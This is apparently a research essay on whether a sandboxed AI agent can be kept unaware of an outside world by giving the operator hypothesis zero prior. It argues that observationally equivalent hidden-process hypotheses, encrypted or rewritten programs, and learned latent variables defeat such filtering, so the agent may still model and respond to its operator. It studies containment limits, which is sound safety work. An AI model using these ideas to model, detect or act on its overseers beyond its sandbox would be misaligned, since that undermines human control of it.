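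Even if the designer tolerates outside worlds that never interfere with the sandbox, a test based on predictions can't single out the ones that do. The hypothesis that an operator changes a cell at step 20,000 makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that a law of the grid changes it then. The test must either keep both, which leaves the operator in the prior, or delete both, which also removes an explanation from inside the sandbox.

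The other option is to examine the code. A test that looks only at the code's text can be decidable, for example "delete any program that contains this planet simulator". But a class that contains every program also contains rewritten versions of the simulator that do the same thing and that the test would miss. The designer could try to delete every program equivalent to the simulator, but equivalence depends on what the programs compute, so Rice's theorem applies again.

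Wolpert considers a simulation that runs under fully homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. If the people running it lost the key, they would need enormous computing resources to read the results, even if the simulation were perfectly accurate. A designer who searched a program's code for an operator or a planet would have the same trouble if the program encrypted its representations of them.

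Deleting only the obvious versions would still make an outside world less probable under a universal prior, since the remaining versions would tend to be longer. Suppose the shortest remaining program is 100 bits longer than the shortest deleted one, and each extra bit halves a program's prior. The remaining program's prior is then lower by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, but it is still above zero. If that program predicts each lamp pattern 5,000 times better than its rivals do, nine patterns are enough to make up the difference.

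The way a surviving program is written can also affect what the agent does. A commenter on cousin_it's earlier post pointed out that when two programs compute the same function, an agent with limited resources may be able to prove things about one that it can't prove about the other. An agent that reasons from source code might therefore choose differently depending on which of the two the designer had kept.

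### Restricting the language or the computer

The designer could avoid sorting arbitrary programs by writing the hypotheses in a language too limited to describe an outside world. Suppose every hypothesis is a fixed rule that determines a cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. These nine cells can form 512 patterns, so there are 2^512 possible rules, or about 10^154. None of them refers to a computer or an operator. Once the agent has seen what follows each of the 512 patterns, only one rule is left, so it has learned the laws of its universe from observation, which the agent with a single universe in its prior could not do.

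This works only if the starting pattern is also fixed or the grid is small. Patterns in the Game of Life can act as a general-purpose computer, so a large grid with unknown contents could contain a machine that simulates other worlds. The agent could then describe something much like an outside world using only cells and Conway's rules. If a single hardware fault made a nine-cell pattern produce a different result than it had elsewhere, that would contradict all 2^512 rules.

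Real systems use similar restricted languages and conservative checks. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, whose verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. The share of safe programs that such a check rejects can grow quickly with program size. In his experiments with very small machines, a simple rule that admitted only machines with no forbidden action anywhere accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. An agent whose hypotheses had to pass a similar check would rule out many harmless theories about its sandbox, one of which might be true.

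Limiting a program's computing resources makes it decidable what the program will do. If each program may run for only T steps, the designer can run it for T steps to find out. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts, so any prediction that arrives before the time is up will be wrong. If memory is limited instead, the task is finite but enormous. A program with m bits of memory can pass through up to 2^m different states before repeating one, and a checker that is always right about such programs needs about m bits of memory.

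A tight memory limit could still exclude many outside worlds without a checker, because simulating a planet and a computer takes much more memory than simulating the grid alone. But the agent can represent an operator without simulating a whole planet. Suppose an operator flips one cell every thousand steps. A program can predict this with a ten-bit counter, and the same program also describes a hidden timer inside the sandbox that flips the cell. A memory limit, or a memory penalty in the prior, strict enough to exclude the operator would also exclude the timer. The program's predictions and memory use don't determine whether the counter represents a timer inside the sandbox or an operator outside it.

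## If the agent may posit unobservable things, does the outside world return under another name?

An agent with zero credence in the outside world may still hold a theory that makes exactly the same predictions as a theory that includes an operator. If the agent cares only about what it observes, it will then act as if it believed in the operator. Vladimir_M raised a version of this problem in *The Friendly AI Game*, and added that an AI might be drawn to actions that affected the outside world even if it treated the unobservable variables in its theories as a mathematical convenience.

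Cousin_it replied that an AI has no reason to theorise about its universe if it knows the complete starting state. But an agent that has to learn about its sandbox needs theories, and some of them will contain unobservable variables, such as the ten-bit counter that could stand for either a timer or an operator.

### Moving the operator's credence to another theory

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to every sequence of observations, whatever the agent does. Let o be a hypothesis that includes an operator. Let p be a hypothesis in which a hidden process inside the sandbox does everything the operator does in o, including responding to the agent in the same way. Then o(h) = p(h) for every history h, so o and p are observationally equivalent.

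Suppose the designer takes the operator's prior credence w(o) and gives it to the partner. Before the change, the agent's average prediction was

ξ(h) = w(o) × o(h) + w(p) × p(h) + (terms for the other hypotheses)

and afterwards it is

ξ′(h) = [w(o) + w(p)] × p(h) + (the same other terms)

These are equal because o(h) and p(h) are equal. The agent's forecast for the next observation is the average for the longer history divided by the average for the shorter one, so its forecasts don't change either.

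The agent's choices also stay the same if its utility depends only on its actions and observations. Moving the credence doesn't change the probability of any history under a plan or the utility of that history, so the agent ranks every plan as before.

In the lamp example, an agent that began with a credence of 0.01 in an operator ended with 0.994 after one pattern. If the designer moves that 0.01 to a hidden process with the same predictions, the agent ends with 0.994 in the hidden process and 0 in the operator. Suppose the operator hypothesis predicts a reward for flashing a reply. The hidden-process hypothesis predicts the same reward, so the agent replies to the real operator while certain that nobody is there.

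In many formal models, a hypothesis is just an assignment of probabilities to observations. In such a model, o and p are the same hypothesis, which people might call either "operator" or "hidden process", so there is no credence to move between them.

### Deleting the operator and rescaling the rest

The designer could instead delete o and scale up the remaining priors so they sum to 1. This changes the agent's predictions, but only by a limited amount if the partner is still in the class.

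Log loss is one way to measure the change. After each observation, the agent's loss is log2(1/q) bits, where q is the probability it had given to what happened. The loss is 1 bit for an event it gave probability 1/2, and 3 bits for an event it gave 1/8. Over a whole history h, the losses add up to log2(1/ξ′(h)).

Let w be the partner's prior credence. Rescaling can only raise it, and none of the terms in ξ′(h) is negative, so

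ξ′(h) ≥ w × p(h)

Taking logarithms gives

log2(1/ξ′(h)) ≤ log2(1/p(h)) + log2(1/w)

The first term on the right is the partner's total loss, which equals that of the deleted operator hypothesis. So however long the history is, the agent loses at most log2(1/w) bits more than the operator hypothesis would have. If w is 2^-30, or about one in a billion, the limit is 30 bits. The proof doesn't assume that either hypothesis is true.

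The table applies this to the lamp. The agent starts with credences of about 0.707 in noise, 0.293 in the original hidden process, and 2^-30 in the operator's partner. The likelihoods for each pattern are the same as before, so each pattern has probability 1/2 under the partner.

| Patterns seen | Agent's total loss (bits) | Partner's total loss (bits) | Agent's credence in the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
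| 1 | 15.0 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 28.2 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 3 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 34.0 | 4 | above 0.9999 |

The agent predicts the first two patterns very badly. By the fourth, it predicts about as well as an agent that believed in the operator from the start, and its extra loss has levelled off at 30 bits.

The bound covers forecasts, not rewards. While its credence in the partner is still small, the agent may make choices that an agent with the operator in its prior would not. It may even avoid the actions that would have produced the evidence.

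### When the zero does make a difference

If the class contains no partner, nothing limits the agent's extra loss. Without the last hypothesis in the lamp example, the agent's best explanation is the original hidden process, which gives each pattern a probability 5,000 times lower than the operator hypothesis does. This adds about 12.3 bits of loss per pattern, or more than 1,200 bits after 100 patterns. A designer who wants the agent to remain unable to predict the operator must therefore delete the partners as well. A designer who tries to sort programs by their predictions faces the same dilemma.

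The argument also fails if the agent's utility depends on something that differs between o and p. Suppose the agent values the operator's happiness. Pressing a button lowers its utility by 1, but if there is an operator, the press also pleases them, which raises its utility by 5. With credence 0.994 in the operator, the agent expects a net gain of about 4 and presses the button. If the designer has moved that credence to the partner, the agent makes the same predictions about what it will observe, but it expects to lose 1 and doesn't press the button.

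*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that an agent that can't distinguish two hidden states with the same observations need not do any worse than one that can, unless the states call for different actions. In the button example they do, because not pressing is worse by 4 if there is an operator, and pressing is worse by 1 if there is not. If the agent has credence 0.994 that there is an operator and 0.006 that there is not, its expected regret (how much worse it expects to do than an agent that knew the truth) is about 0.006 if it presses and about 3.98 if it doesn't.

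Cousin_it's AI cares about the contents of certain cells, which it may not observe directly. The equivalence argument still applies to such an agent if o and p agree about those cells as well as about its observations. In general, the two hypotheses must agree about everything the agent's utility depends on. If the class contains a partner, moving the credence therefore changes an agent's choices only if its goals depend on something beyond what the two hypotheses agree about, such as the operator's happiness. A designer who wants the agent to ignore the outside world has little reason to give it such a goal.

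### Can the agent do without hidden variables?

The designer might try to forbid unobservable variables altogether. The philosopher Carl Hempel considered whether science needs them in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958). Suppose the purpose of theoretical terms is to connect some observations with others. If the terms don't do this, science doesn't need them. If they do, a law could connect the observations directly, so science still doesn't need the terms.

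The logician William Craig had already proved in 1953 that such a replacement exists for any theory in formal logic whose theorems an algorithm can list. He keeps only the theorems on the list that mention nothing unobservable. These could serve as axioms, but there may be no algorithm for deciding whether a given sentence is one of them. Craig therefore replaces the nth theorem on the shortened list with a sentence that repeats it n times, joined by "and". To check whether a sentence is an axiom, an algorithm counts the repetitions, finds the theorem at that place in the list and compares it with the repeated sentence. The new theory has all the observable consequences of the old one and no terms for unobservable things.

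This won't help the designer much. The new theory usually has infinitely many axioms, and the method produces them by running the old theory. An agent that applied Craig's method to a theory about an operator would get a list of predictions that never mentions the operator, but it would need the operator theory to write the list. It also couldn't store a complete list in advance. A lamp that is on or off at each step has about a trillion possible histories of 40 steps, while a theory with a hidden counter might need only ten bits of memory to predict the lamp.

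Hempel's own answer to the dilemma was that theories support inductive inferences, as well as letting scientists deduce some observations from others. Suppose the agent thinks a single hidden cause produces both the lamp's flashes and some odd changes in the cells. If it sees the lamp flash, it can guess that cells may be changing in a part of the grid it has never watched. A list of past regularities would give it less reason to expect this.

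Some statisticians treat hidden variables as summaries of data. Factor analysis, for example, explains correlations between test scores by positing an underlying factor such as verbal ability. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's view that, empirically, verbal ability is "nothing more than a shorthand for the observations of the correlations". Everitt adds that such variables can still be extremely helpful. An agent could treat a variable that tracks the operator the same way, using it every day without thinking that it stands for anything.

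In *Theories*, written in 1929, the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested a less drastic way to rewrite a theory. His method replaces each theoretical term with a variable and adds "there is something such that" at the front. Take the theory "the operator acts every thousand steps, and the lamp flashes whenever the operator acts". Its Ramsey sentence is "there is something that acts every thousand steps, and the lamp flashes whenever it acts". This sentence has the same observable consequences as the original and is just as short. It no longer contains the word "operator", but it still requires something that does what the operator did.

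The "something" in a Ramsey sentence need not be outside the sandbox. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's claim that we can learn only the structure of the world from physics, and his criticism applies to Ramsey sentences too. If any collection of things can count as the "something", then a collection with the right structure exists as long as there are enough things. In a large grid, the agent could pick an arbitrary set of cell changes that happen every thousand steps and count those as the "something". It could then accept the Ramsey sentence while remaining certain that nothing exists beyond the grid.

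### Using a theory without believing it

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a scientist can accept a theory without believing what it claims about unobservable things. He calls this view constructive empiricism. To accept a theory, the scientist must believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it claims about observable things is true. The scientist also commits to using the theory to explain events and plan research.

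An agent could have credence 0 in "there is an operator" and credence 0.994 in "everything I observe will be as if there were an operator". This is consistent, because the second claim can be true when the first is false. The agent with the partner hypothesis has these credences. If it also accepts the operator theory in van Fraassen's sense, it will use the theory to predict how "the operator" would react to a message, and it will send the message if that reaction suits its goals.

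Paul Horwich, in *On the Nature and Norms of Theoretical Commitment* (1991), doubts that accepting a theory in this way differs from believing it. A person who relied on a theory in every prediction, explanation and decision would seem to have everything belief involves. If Horwich is right, the agent believes in the operator, and the zero in its prior is not an accurate measure of its beliefs. If van Fraassen is right, the agent doesn't believe in the operator but behaves as if it did whenever its goals concern only observable things, so the designer gets no extra safety on either view.

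Van Fraassen's position also depends on the operator staying unobservable. He counts the moons of Jupiter as observable, because astronauts could travel there and see them, but not the particles that physicists infer from tracks in a detector. If the sandbox agent gained access to a camera in the operator's office, the operator would become observable to it. Believing that the operator theory is empirically adequate would then include believing in the operator.

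Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, goes further and proposes that physics should start from what an agent should expect to observe next, not from what the world is like. His approach doesn't assume an external world, but it predicts that agents will seem to live in one, as an approximate description of their experience. This is a philosophical proposal about the foundations of physics, not a result about artificial agents. If it is right, though, an agent that predicted only its own observations could still find that describing an external world was the best way to summarize its predictions.

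### What the inside theory is about

Suppose the agent's theory posits a hidden process X that flashes the lamp, answers messages and goes quiet for eight hours each night. An operator really does all this. Philosophers disagree about whether the theory is then about the operator.

Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that a word refers to something only if the speaker has the right kind of causal connection with it. He imagined that everyone has always been a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that supplies all their experiences. When such a brain uses the word "vat", it refers to something like the vats in its computer-generated experience, or the parts of the program that produce them. It doesn't refer to real vats, because it lacks the causal connection that we have with them. In its language, "I am a brain in a vat" is false, because the brain isn't in one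 of the vats that its word refers to. Putnam concluded that the claim is false whenever anyone makes it.

If he is right, the designer may have given zero credence to the wrong claim. An agent that had spent its whole existence in the Game of Life might use the word "computers" for the patterns there that can compute. Its sentence "I run on a computer" would then be about those patterns, not the machine that the designer was worried about. If the agent doesn't run on such a pattern, the sentence is false and the agent is right to give it zero credence.

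The name X is different, because the operator causes the flashes that led the agent to introduce it. On a causal view, X may well refer to the operator. The agent would then have many true beliefs about the operator's habits and one false belief about where the operator is. But if the agent defined X as "the process inside the grid that causes the flashes", nothing would fit the definition, so X would not refer to anything. Putnam's example avoids this complication, since nobody built his vats and nobody outside them sends messages.

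Anthony Brueckner objected in *Brains in a Vat* (1986) that Putnam's argument may show only that "I am a brain in a vat" is false in whatever language I speak. To conclude that I am not a brain in a vat, I must also know that my words mean what they would mean outside one, and the sceptic doubts that. Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), replied that if Putnam's theory of reference is right, the sceptic should say that we may lack the concepts to express the truth about our situation. The unaware agent would be in this position, since it can't even consider that there is an operator. Putnam's argument also doesn't apply to a brain that someone put in a vat yesterday, because its words would keep their earlier meanings. The same would be true of an agent that learned its words outside the sandbox.

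David Chalmers argues in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) that a person who has always lived in a simulation would still have mostly true beliefs about tables and chairs. He takes the simulation hypothesis to be a claim about what these things are made of and where they came from, not a claim that they are unreal. He breaks the hypothesis into three parts: beings outside physical space and time created the physical world, computation underlies physical processes, and our minds are outside physical space but interact with it.

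If this is right, a sandbox agent could learn that its grid is an array in a computer's memory and keep nearly all its beliefs about cells and patterns. An agent with a zero prior would be wrong about what underlies the grid but could still be right about the grid itself. The theory of X would also be largely true, because the operator has the causal structure that the theory attributes to X.

Jonathan Vogel disagrees in *Space, Structuralism, and Skepticism* (2019). He argues that two different properties can have the same causal role, and that spatial properties in particular are more than a causal role. On his view, something in a computer can behave just like a table without having a table's shape. The theory of X could likewise get every causal relation right and still be false about what X is.

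The answer matters to a designer who wants to claim that the agent has no beliefs about the outside world. It doesn't affect what the agent does, since two agents with observationally equivalent theories and the same goals about their observations will act alike, whatever the terms in those theories refer to.

### Whether learners form such variables unprompted

Several recent results suggest that capable agents have to learn a lot about whatever affects their success, so an agent might develop a theory of X even if no one supplied it. None of these results shows that an agent must come to think of an outside world.

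*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned a model of its environment. It also shows how to extract the model by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose someone wants to know how often pressing a switch opens a door. For different values of k, they ask the agent to bet, with its first action, on whether 100 presses will open the door at most k times or more than k times, and then to make the presses. If the agent changes its bet when k reaches about 30, it is acting as though each press has about a 0.3 probability of opening the door.

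The true probability P and the estimate differ by at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle and δ is its maximum failure rate relative to a perfect agent. If P is 0.5, n is 1,001 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.024. The researchers also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

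The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, that its laws never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent can see the complete state. The last assumption rules out a hidden operator. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables if it could see only part of the state. They don't claim that the agent uses the model for planning, and they make no claim about what it "knows" in a deeper sense. An agent whose goals all concern the next step need not have learned a model.

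*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and sometimes act at random, if their failure rate is below one half. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, its choices reveal the probabilities of moving between states. This works because the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states, and an agent can achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This fits the equivalence argument, in which what lies behind the observations matters only to an agent with goals about it.

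An agent with goals about observable things may still need to remember some evidence of the operator. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that works in several environments without being told which one it is in. Suppose the agent always reaches the same fork in a corridor. Going left is much better when the operator is on duty, and going right is much better when the operator is away, but the fork looks the same either way. They prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both cases must reach the fork with different memories in each.

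For instance, suppose the agent reaches the fork at step 10, each step reduces the value of later rewards by 1%, and the wrong turn costs 10 units. If the agent's overall result is within 1 unit of the best possible in each case, its two distributions of memories must differ by at least 0.78, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem doesn't assume that the agent uses Bayes' rule or has a correct theory of the hidden situation, so it also applies to an agent with a zero prior. But the memory could be as simple as "the lamp flashed this morning". It doesn't have to describe the operator or be enough to reconstruct how the environment works.

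In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying bets on future observations. Suppose an event has a probability of at least 0.75 after one history and at most 0.25 after another. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories will bet wrongly after at least one of them. If a tenth of the tests are of this kind, that agent's average regret is at least 0.033, where 0 is perfect and 1 is total failure, so an agent with lower regret must have different memories after the two histories.

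However, Nayebi notes that different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour, so competence doesn't require a particular theory of what is hidden. Suppose two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests and remember only the distinctions that the tests require. He proves that, under some further conditions, their memories are the same except for their labels. One agent might describe its memory as the operator's mood and the other as the state of a hidden process, but the contents would correspond exactly. The result covers only distinctions that the tests probe, so if nothing in the sandbox ever depended on the operator's mood, neither agent would need to track it.

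Earlier experiments found hidden variables in small transformers, the type of neural network used in language models. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on sequences of three symbols produced by a process with three hidden states. Its only task was to predict the next symbol, and it was never given the states. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each state, and the possible combinations of these probabilities form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. The researchers found a close copy of this fractal in the network's internal activity.

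In a second process, many different beliefs about the hidden state lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The network still represented those beliefs differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31).

The processes had only three to five hidden states, and the researchers needed to know the ideal observer's beliefs in advance to find them in the network. They didn't test whether the network uses these representations to update its predictions. Infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same data, and the researchers expect a network to represent the states of a minimal one. If an operator's habits influenced the data, such a network might well track those habits, but nothing in its training would favour an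 operator over a hidden process that affected the data in the same way.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two agents that make the same predictions must have matching hidden variables. Suppose two lamps stand at opposite ends of the grid. Each day the operator sets both to red or both to green, and their brightness then varies independently. The operator's choice of colour satisfies two conditions. An observer who knows the colour learns nothing more about one lamp by looking at the other (mediation), and either lamp alone is enough to identify the colour (redundancy). Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

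They prove that if another theory makes the same predictions about the lamps, and has a hidden variable that fully explains the connection between them, that variable must also determine the day's colour. An agent that can't believe in an operator might attribute the colour to the phase of a hidden clock. But anyone who knew the phase and the agent's theory could work out which colour the operator had chosen.

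They also prove that no other kind of variable comes with this guarantee. The agent could use either lamp as the variable that explains the connection, so a variable that can be translated into every such theory must be one that can be worked out from either lamp alone. The guarantee covers the colour, but not the operator's reason for choosing it or the fact that an operator chose it. An approximate version applies to lamps that don't always match, and its guarantee weakens as mismatches become more frequent. If the operator controlled only one of the lamps and the other varied independently, the theorem would not require the agent's hidden variable to carry any information about the operator.

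## How would the agent explain signals that come from outside?

An agent that rules out the outside world will explain an outside signal with whichever remaining hypothesis best predicts it. More evidence usually makes the agent more confident in that hypothesis, even though it is false. The harm this does depends on whether the outside influence stays constant and on how the agent uses its conclusions.

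### The closest wrong hypothesis

Statisticians measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the true probability of an observation x, and Q(x) is the probability that a hypothesis gives it, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log2[ P(x) / Q(x) ]

where the sum covers every possible observation. This is the average extra log loss per observation, in bits, that a forecaster suffers by using Q instead of the truth. It is 0 if Q matches P exactly and positive otherwise.

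Suppose an operator's interference makes a lamp come on at random 70% of the time. The agent considers only two hypotheses, that the lamp comes on 50% of the time and that it comes on 90% of the time, so both are false. The divergence from the true distribution is about 0.119 bits for the 50% hypothesis and 0.222 bits for the 90% hypothesis, so each observation favours the 50% hypothesis by about 0.103 bits on average. If the agent starts at even odds and the lamp is on in 70 of the first 100 steps, the odds move to about 1,260 to 1 in favour of the 50% hypothesis. After 200 steps with the same proportion, they are more than a million to one.

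Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general version of this. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much larger hypothesis classes and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates. Their theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses near the closest one, and that the class is not too complex.

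Berk showed that when several hypotheses are equally close, the posterior may never settle. Suppose the lamp is on half the time, and the agent considers only 25% and 75%, starting from even odds. Each step with the lamp on triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each step with it off divides them by three. Whenever the lamp has been on for ten more steps than it has been off, the agent gives odds of 59,049 to 1 in favour of 75%. But in a long random sequence, the steps with the lamp off will at some point outnumber the steps with it on by ten, and the agent will then be just as confident of 25%. It will keep switching between the two forever.

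### An outside light that looks like an inside one

An agent can predict perfectly and still be wrong about the inside of its sandbox. Suppose it measures the brightness of a spot that receives 2 units from a source inside the sandbox and 1 unit from a light outside. Its readings average 3, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The agent knows how large the noise is but is certain that the outside contributes 0, so it estimates that the inside source contributes about 3.

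The agent measures its uncertainty by the standard error of this estimate, which is 1 divided by the square root of the number of readings. After 100 readings the standard error is 0.1, so the estimate is ten standard errors from the true value. The table compares this agent with one whose initial best guess for the outside contribution is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Both agents start with no information about the inside source, and the readings average exactly 3.

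| Readings | Both agents' estimate of the inside source | Uncertainty if the outside is fixed at 0 | Standard errors from the truth | Uncertainty if the outside is left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.12 |
| 25 | 3 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.005 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.00005 |

In this example, both agents reach the same estimate, but the zero prior makes the first agent overconfident in it. The first agent becomes more certain with every reading, though its estimate gets no more accurate. The second agent knows that the readings reveal only the total, so its uncertainty about the inside source never falls below 1, and the true value of 2 is always well within its range.

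The agent's forecasts are still perfect. The hypothesis "the inside source is 3" gives exactly the right probability to every reading, so its divergence from the truth is 0. The agent will make a mistake only if it needs to know the brightness of the inside source alone. If it moved the source to a corner that the outside light doesn't reach, it would expect a brightness of 3 and get 2.

### Weak and constant influences

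A constant outside influence is therefore harmless to an agent that only wants to predict the total, and a weak one does little harm even if it varies. Suppose the outside light flickers between 0.9 and 1.1, and the agent always predicts an average of 3. The agent loses about 0.007 bits per reading, or 7 bits over 1,000 readings, compared with a forecaster who always knows the light's current level. If the light flickered between 0 and 2 instead, the loss would be a hundred times larger.

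The agent runs into trouble when a constant outside influence changes. Suppose the operator switches off the outside light after 100 readings. The brightness falls to 2, but the agent still assumes that one unchanging source explains everything it has seen. After another 100 readings its estimate is 2.5, with a standard error of 0.07. The inside source's true brightness and the current brightness are both 2, seven standard errors below the estimate. If the light stays off, the estimate eventually approaches 2 because the later readings outnumber the earlier ones, but the agent will still be wrong about why the first 100 readings were so bright.

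### When the agent's actions affect the evidence

Berk's theorem describes an observer, but the sandbox agent also acts, and its actions affect what it sees next. Economists have studied this problem in people who overrate their own ability. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, consider an agent that repeatedly chooses an action e and sees the output

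Q(e, a, φ) + noise

where a is the agent's ability and φ is an unknown feature of its situation. Output rises with both a and φ, and the best action is higher when φ is higher. The agent is certain that its ability is greater than it really is. It uses Bayes' rule to learn about φ, and each time takes the action that it expects to produce the most.

One of their examples is a team member who overrates himself and is disappointed by the team's results. He concludes that his teammates are less able than he thought and takes over more of their work. This makes the results worse, which he takes as further evidence against his teammates.

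The false belief about ability can be replaced by a false belief about the outside world. Suppose a machine in the sandbox has an unknown quality φ, and a better machine needs a higher dial setting. Its average output is

φ + (outside contribution) − 0.8 × |dial − φ|

so a setting that is wrong by 1 costs 0.8 units. The true quality is 10, but an operator secretly removes one unit of output each time. The outside contribution is therefore −1, and the agent is certain that it is 0. The best dial setting is 10, which yields 9.

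Suppose the agent starts with the dial at 10 and keeps each setting long enough to learn the average output. It expected 10 units and gets 9. The only explanation it allows is that the machine is worse than it thought, which would also mean the dial is slightly too high. A quality of 9.44 would account for the output, so the agent lowers the dial to 9.44. It now thinks the setting is perfect, but the change has reduced the output further.

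| Dial setting | Average output | Agent's new estimate of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.44 |
| 9.44 | 8.56 | 8.95 |
| 8.95 | 8.16 | 8.51 |
| … | … | … |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The process stops at 5, where the agent expects 5 units and gets 5. It has lost almost half of the output it could have had, because of a theft of one unit. If it had been unable to move the dial, its estimate would have stayed at 9.44. (The theorems of Heidhues and colleagues require a smooth curve where this formula has a sharp corner, but that would barely change the figures.)

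Heidhues and colleagues prove that the ability to act on what it learns makes the agent's beliefs and results worse if two conditions hold. First, the best action must rise with φ but not with the quantity that the agent overestimates. In the dial example, the best setting doesn't depend on the outside contribution. Second, the agent must start with an action that isn't too far below the best one. They also show that the agent ends up further from the best action when errors reduce output more. If each unit of error on the dial reduced output by 0.9 instead of 0.8, the agent would end up with the dial at 0 and no output.

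A zero prior is more damaging if outsiders secretly take from the sandbox than if they secretly give to it. If the operator secretly added a unit instead of removing one, the agent would underestimate the outside contribution, and output would be higher than it expected. It would raise its estimate of the machine's quality and turn the dial up. But the wrong setting would reduce output, which would count as evidence against the new estimate. The agent would settle at about 10.56 and lose only 0.44 units. For output functions of this type, Heidhues and colleagues prove that an agent that underestimates the fixed quantity always loses less than the error in its belief, whereas an agent that overestimates it can lose many times its error.

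The mistake does no harm in the long run if output depends only on the action and a combination of the two quantities, such as their sum. Suppose the agent opens a shutter according to the total brightness of the spot in the earlier example. It is wrong about both sources, but the errors cancel, so it opens the shutter by the right amount. The agent can't separate the two quantities using its observations, but it can choose the best action without doing so.

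Some experimental evidence from people supports the theory. Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, found that overconfident participants repeatedly took poor actions, misread the results, and formed increasingly mistaken beliefs.

### When the agent doesn't find the best hypothesis

In the cases so far, the agent at least settles on an explanation that fits what it sees. But Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case in which the posterior moves away from the best available hypothesis, even though the prior gave it substantial weight.

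One experiment generated points on a graph by tossing a fair coin. On heads, the point had a random horizontal position between −1 and 1, and a height of 0 plus some noise. On tails, the point was exactly at the centre, with no noise. A Bayesian learner could fit a flat line or a curve of any degree up to 50, but under every hypothesis, the noise was the same everywhere. The best available hypothesis was a flat line at height 0, which is the true average height, but after 100 points the learner favoured complicated curves that predicted the heights badly.

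This happens because the learner predicts by averaging its hypotheses. The complicated curves differed in height at most positions but were close together near the centre, so their average predicted little noise at the centre and more elsewhere. That is the true pattern, though no single hypothesis contained it. The average therefore had a better log loss than the flat line, even though the individual curves were much worse. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "hypercompression".

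In a similar experiment with many input variables, the learner did eventually recover, but it took longer when it could use up to 100 variables than when it could use up to 50. Grünwald and van Ommen think it would never recover with infinitely many, though they note that their experiments don't prove this. The learner had no trouble in the same experiments when the noise was even. An operator who interferes with a sandbox only in certain situations could create uneven noise, and an agent that expected even noise might adopt needlessly complicated theories about its sandbox.

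Some wrong assumptions about noise are much less serious. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner can assume bell-shaped noise and still recover the right curve when the noise has a different shape, provided their other conditions hold.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make the learner respond less strongly to evidence. They raise each hypothesis's likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, so that

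new credence in ν is proportional to w(ν) × ν(h)^η

This is Bayes' rule when the learning rate η is 1, and the agent learns nothing when η is 0. At 0.4, evidence that favours one hypothesis by 10 to 1 counts as only about 2.5 to 1. SafeBayes tries several learning rates on the data. For each rate, it predicts every observation from the earlier ones and measures the expected log loss of one hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. It then picks the rate with the lowest total loss. Because the method scores hypotheses individually, an average of bad ones gains no advantage.

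SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 for the curves and predicted well. It did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the learner's assumptions were correct. In their supplementary material, Grünwald and van Ommen say that it can't solve some other misspecification problems. SafeBayes also can't undo a prior that excludes the outside world, whatever the learning rate.

### Could the agent notice that something is wrong?

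An agent could test its theories instead of only comparing them with each other. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that good statisticians do this all the time. They fit a Bayesian model, check it against the data, and revise it if it fails. Gelman and Shalizi point out that the checking and revising are not part of Bayesian confirmation theory, so a designer would have to add them to a strict Bayesian agent.

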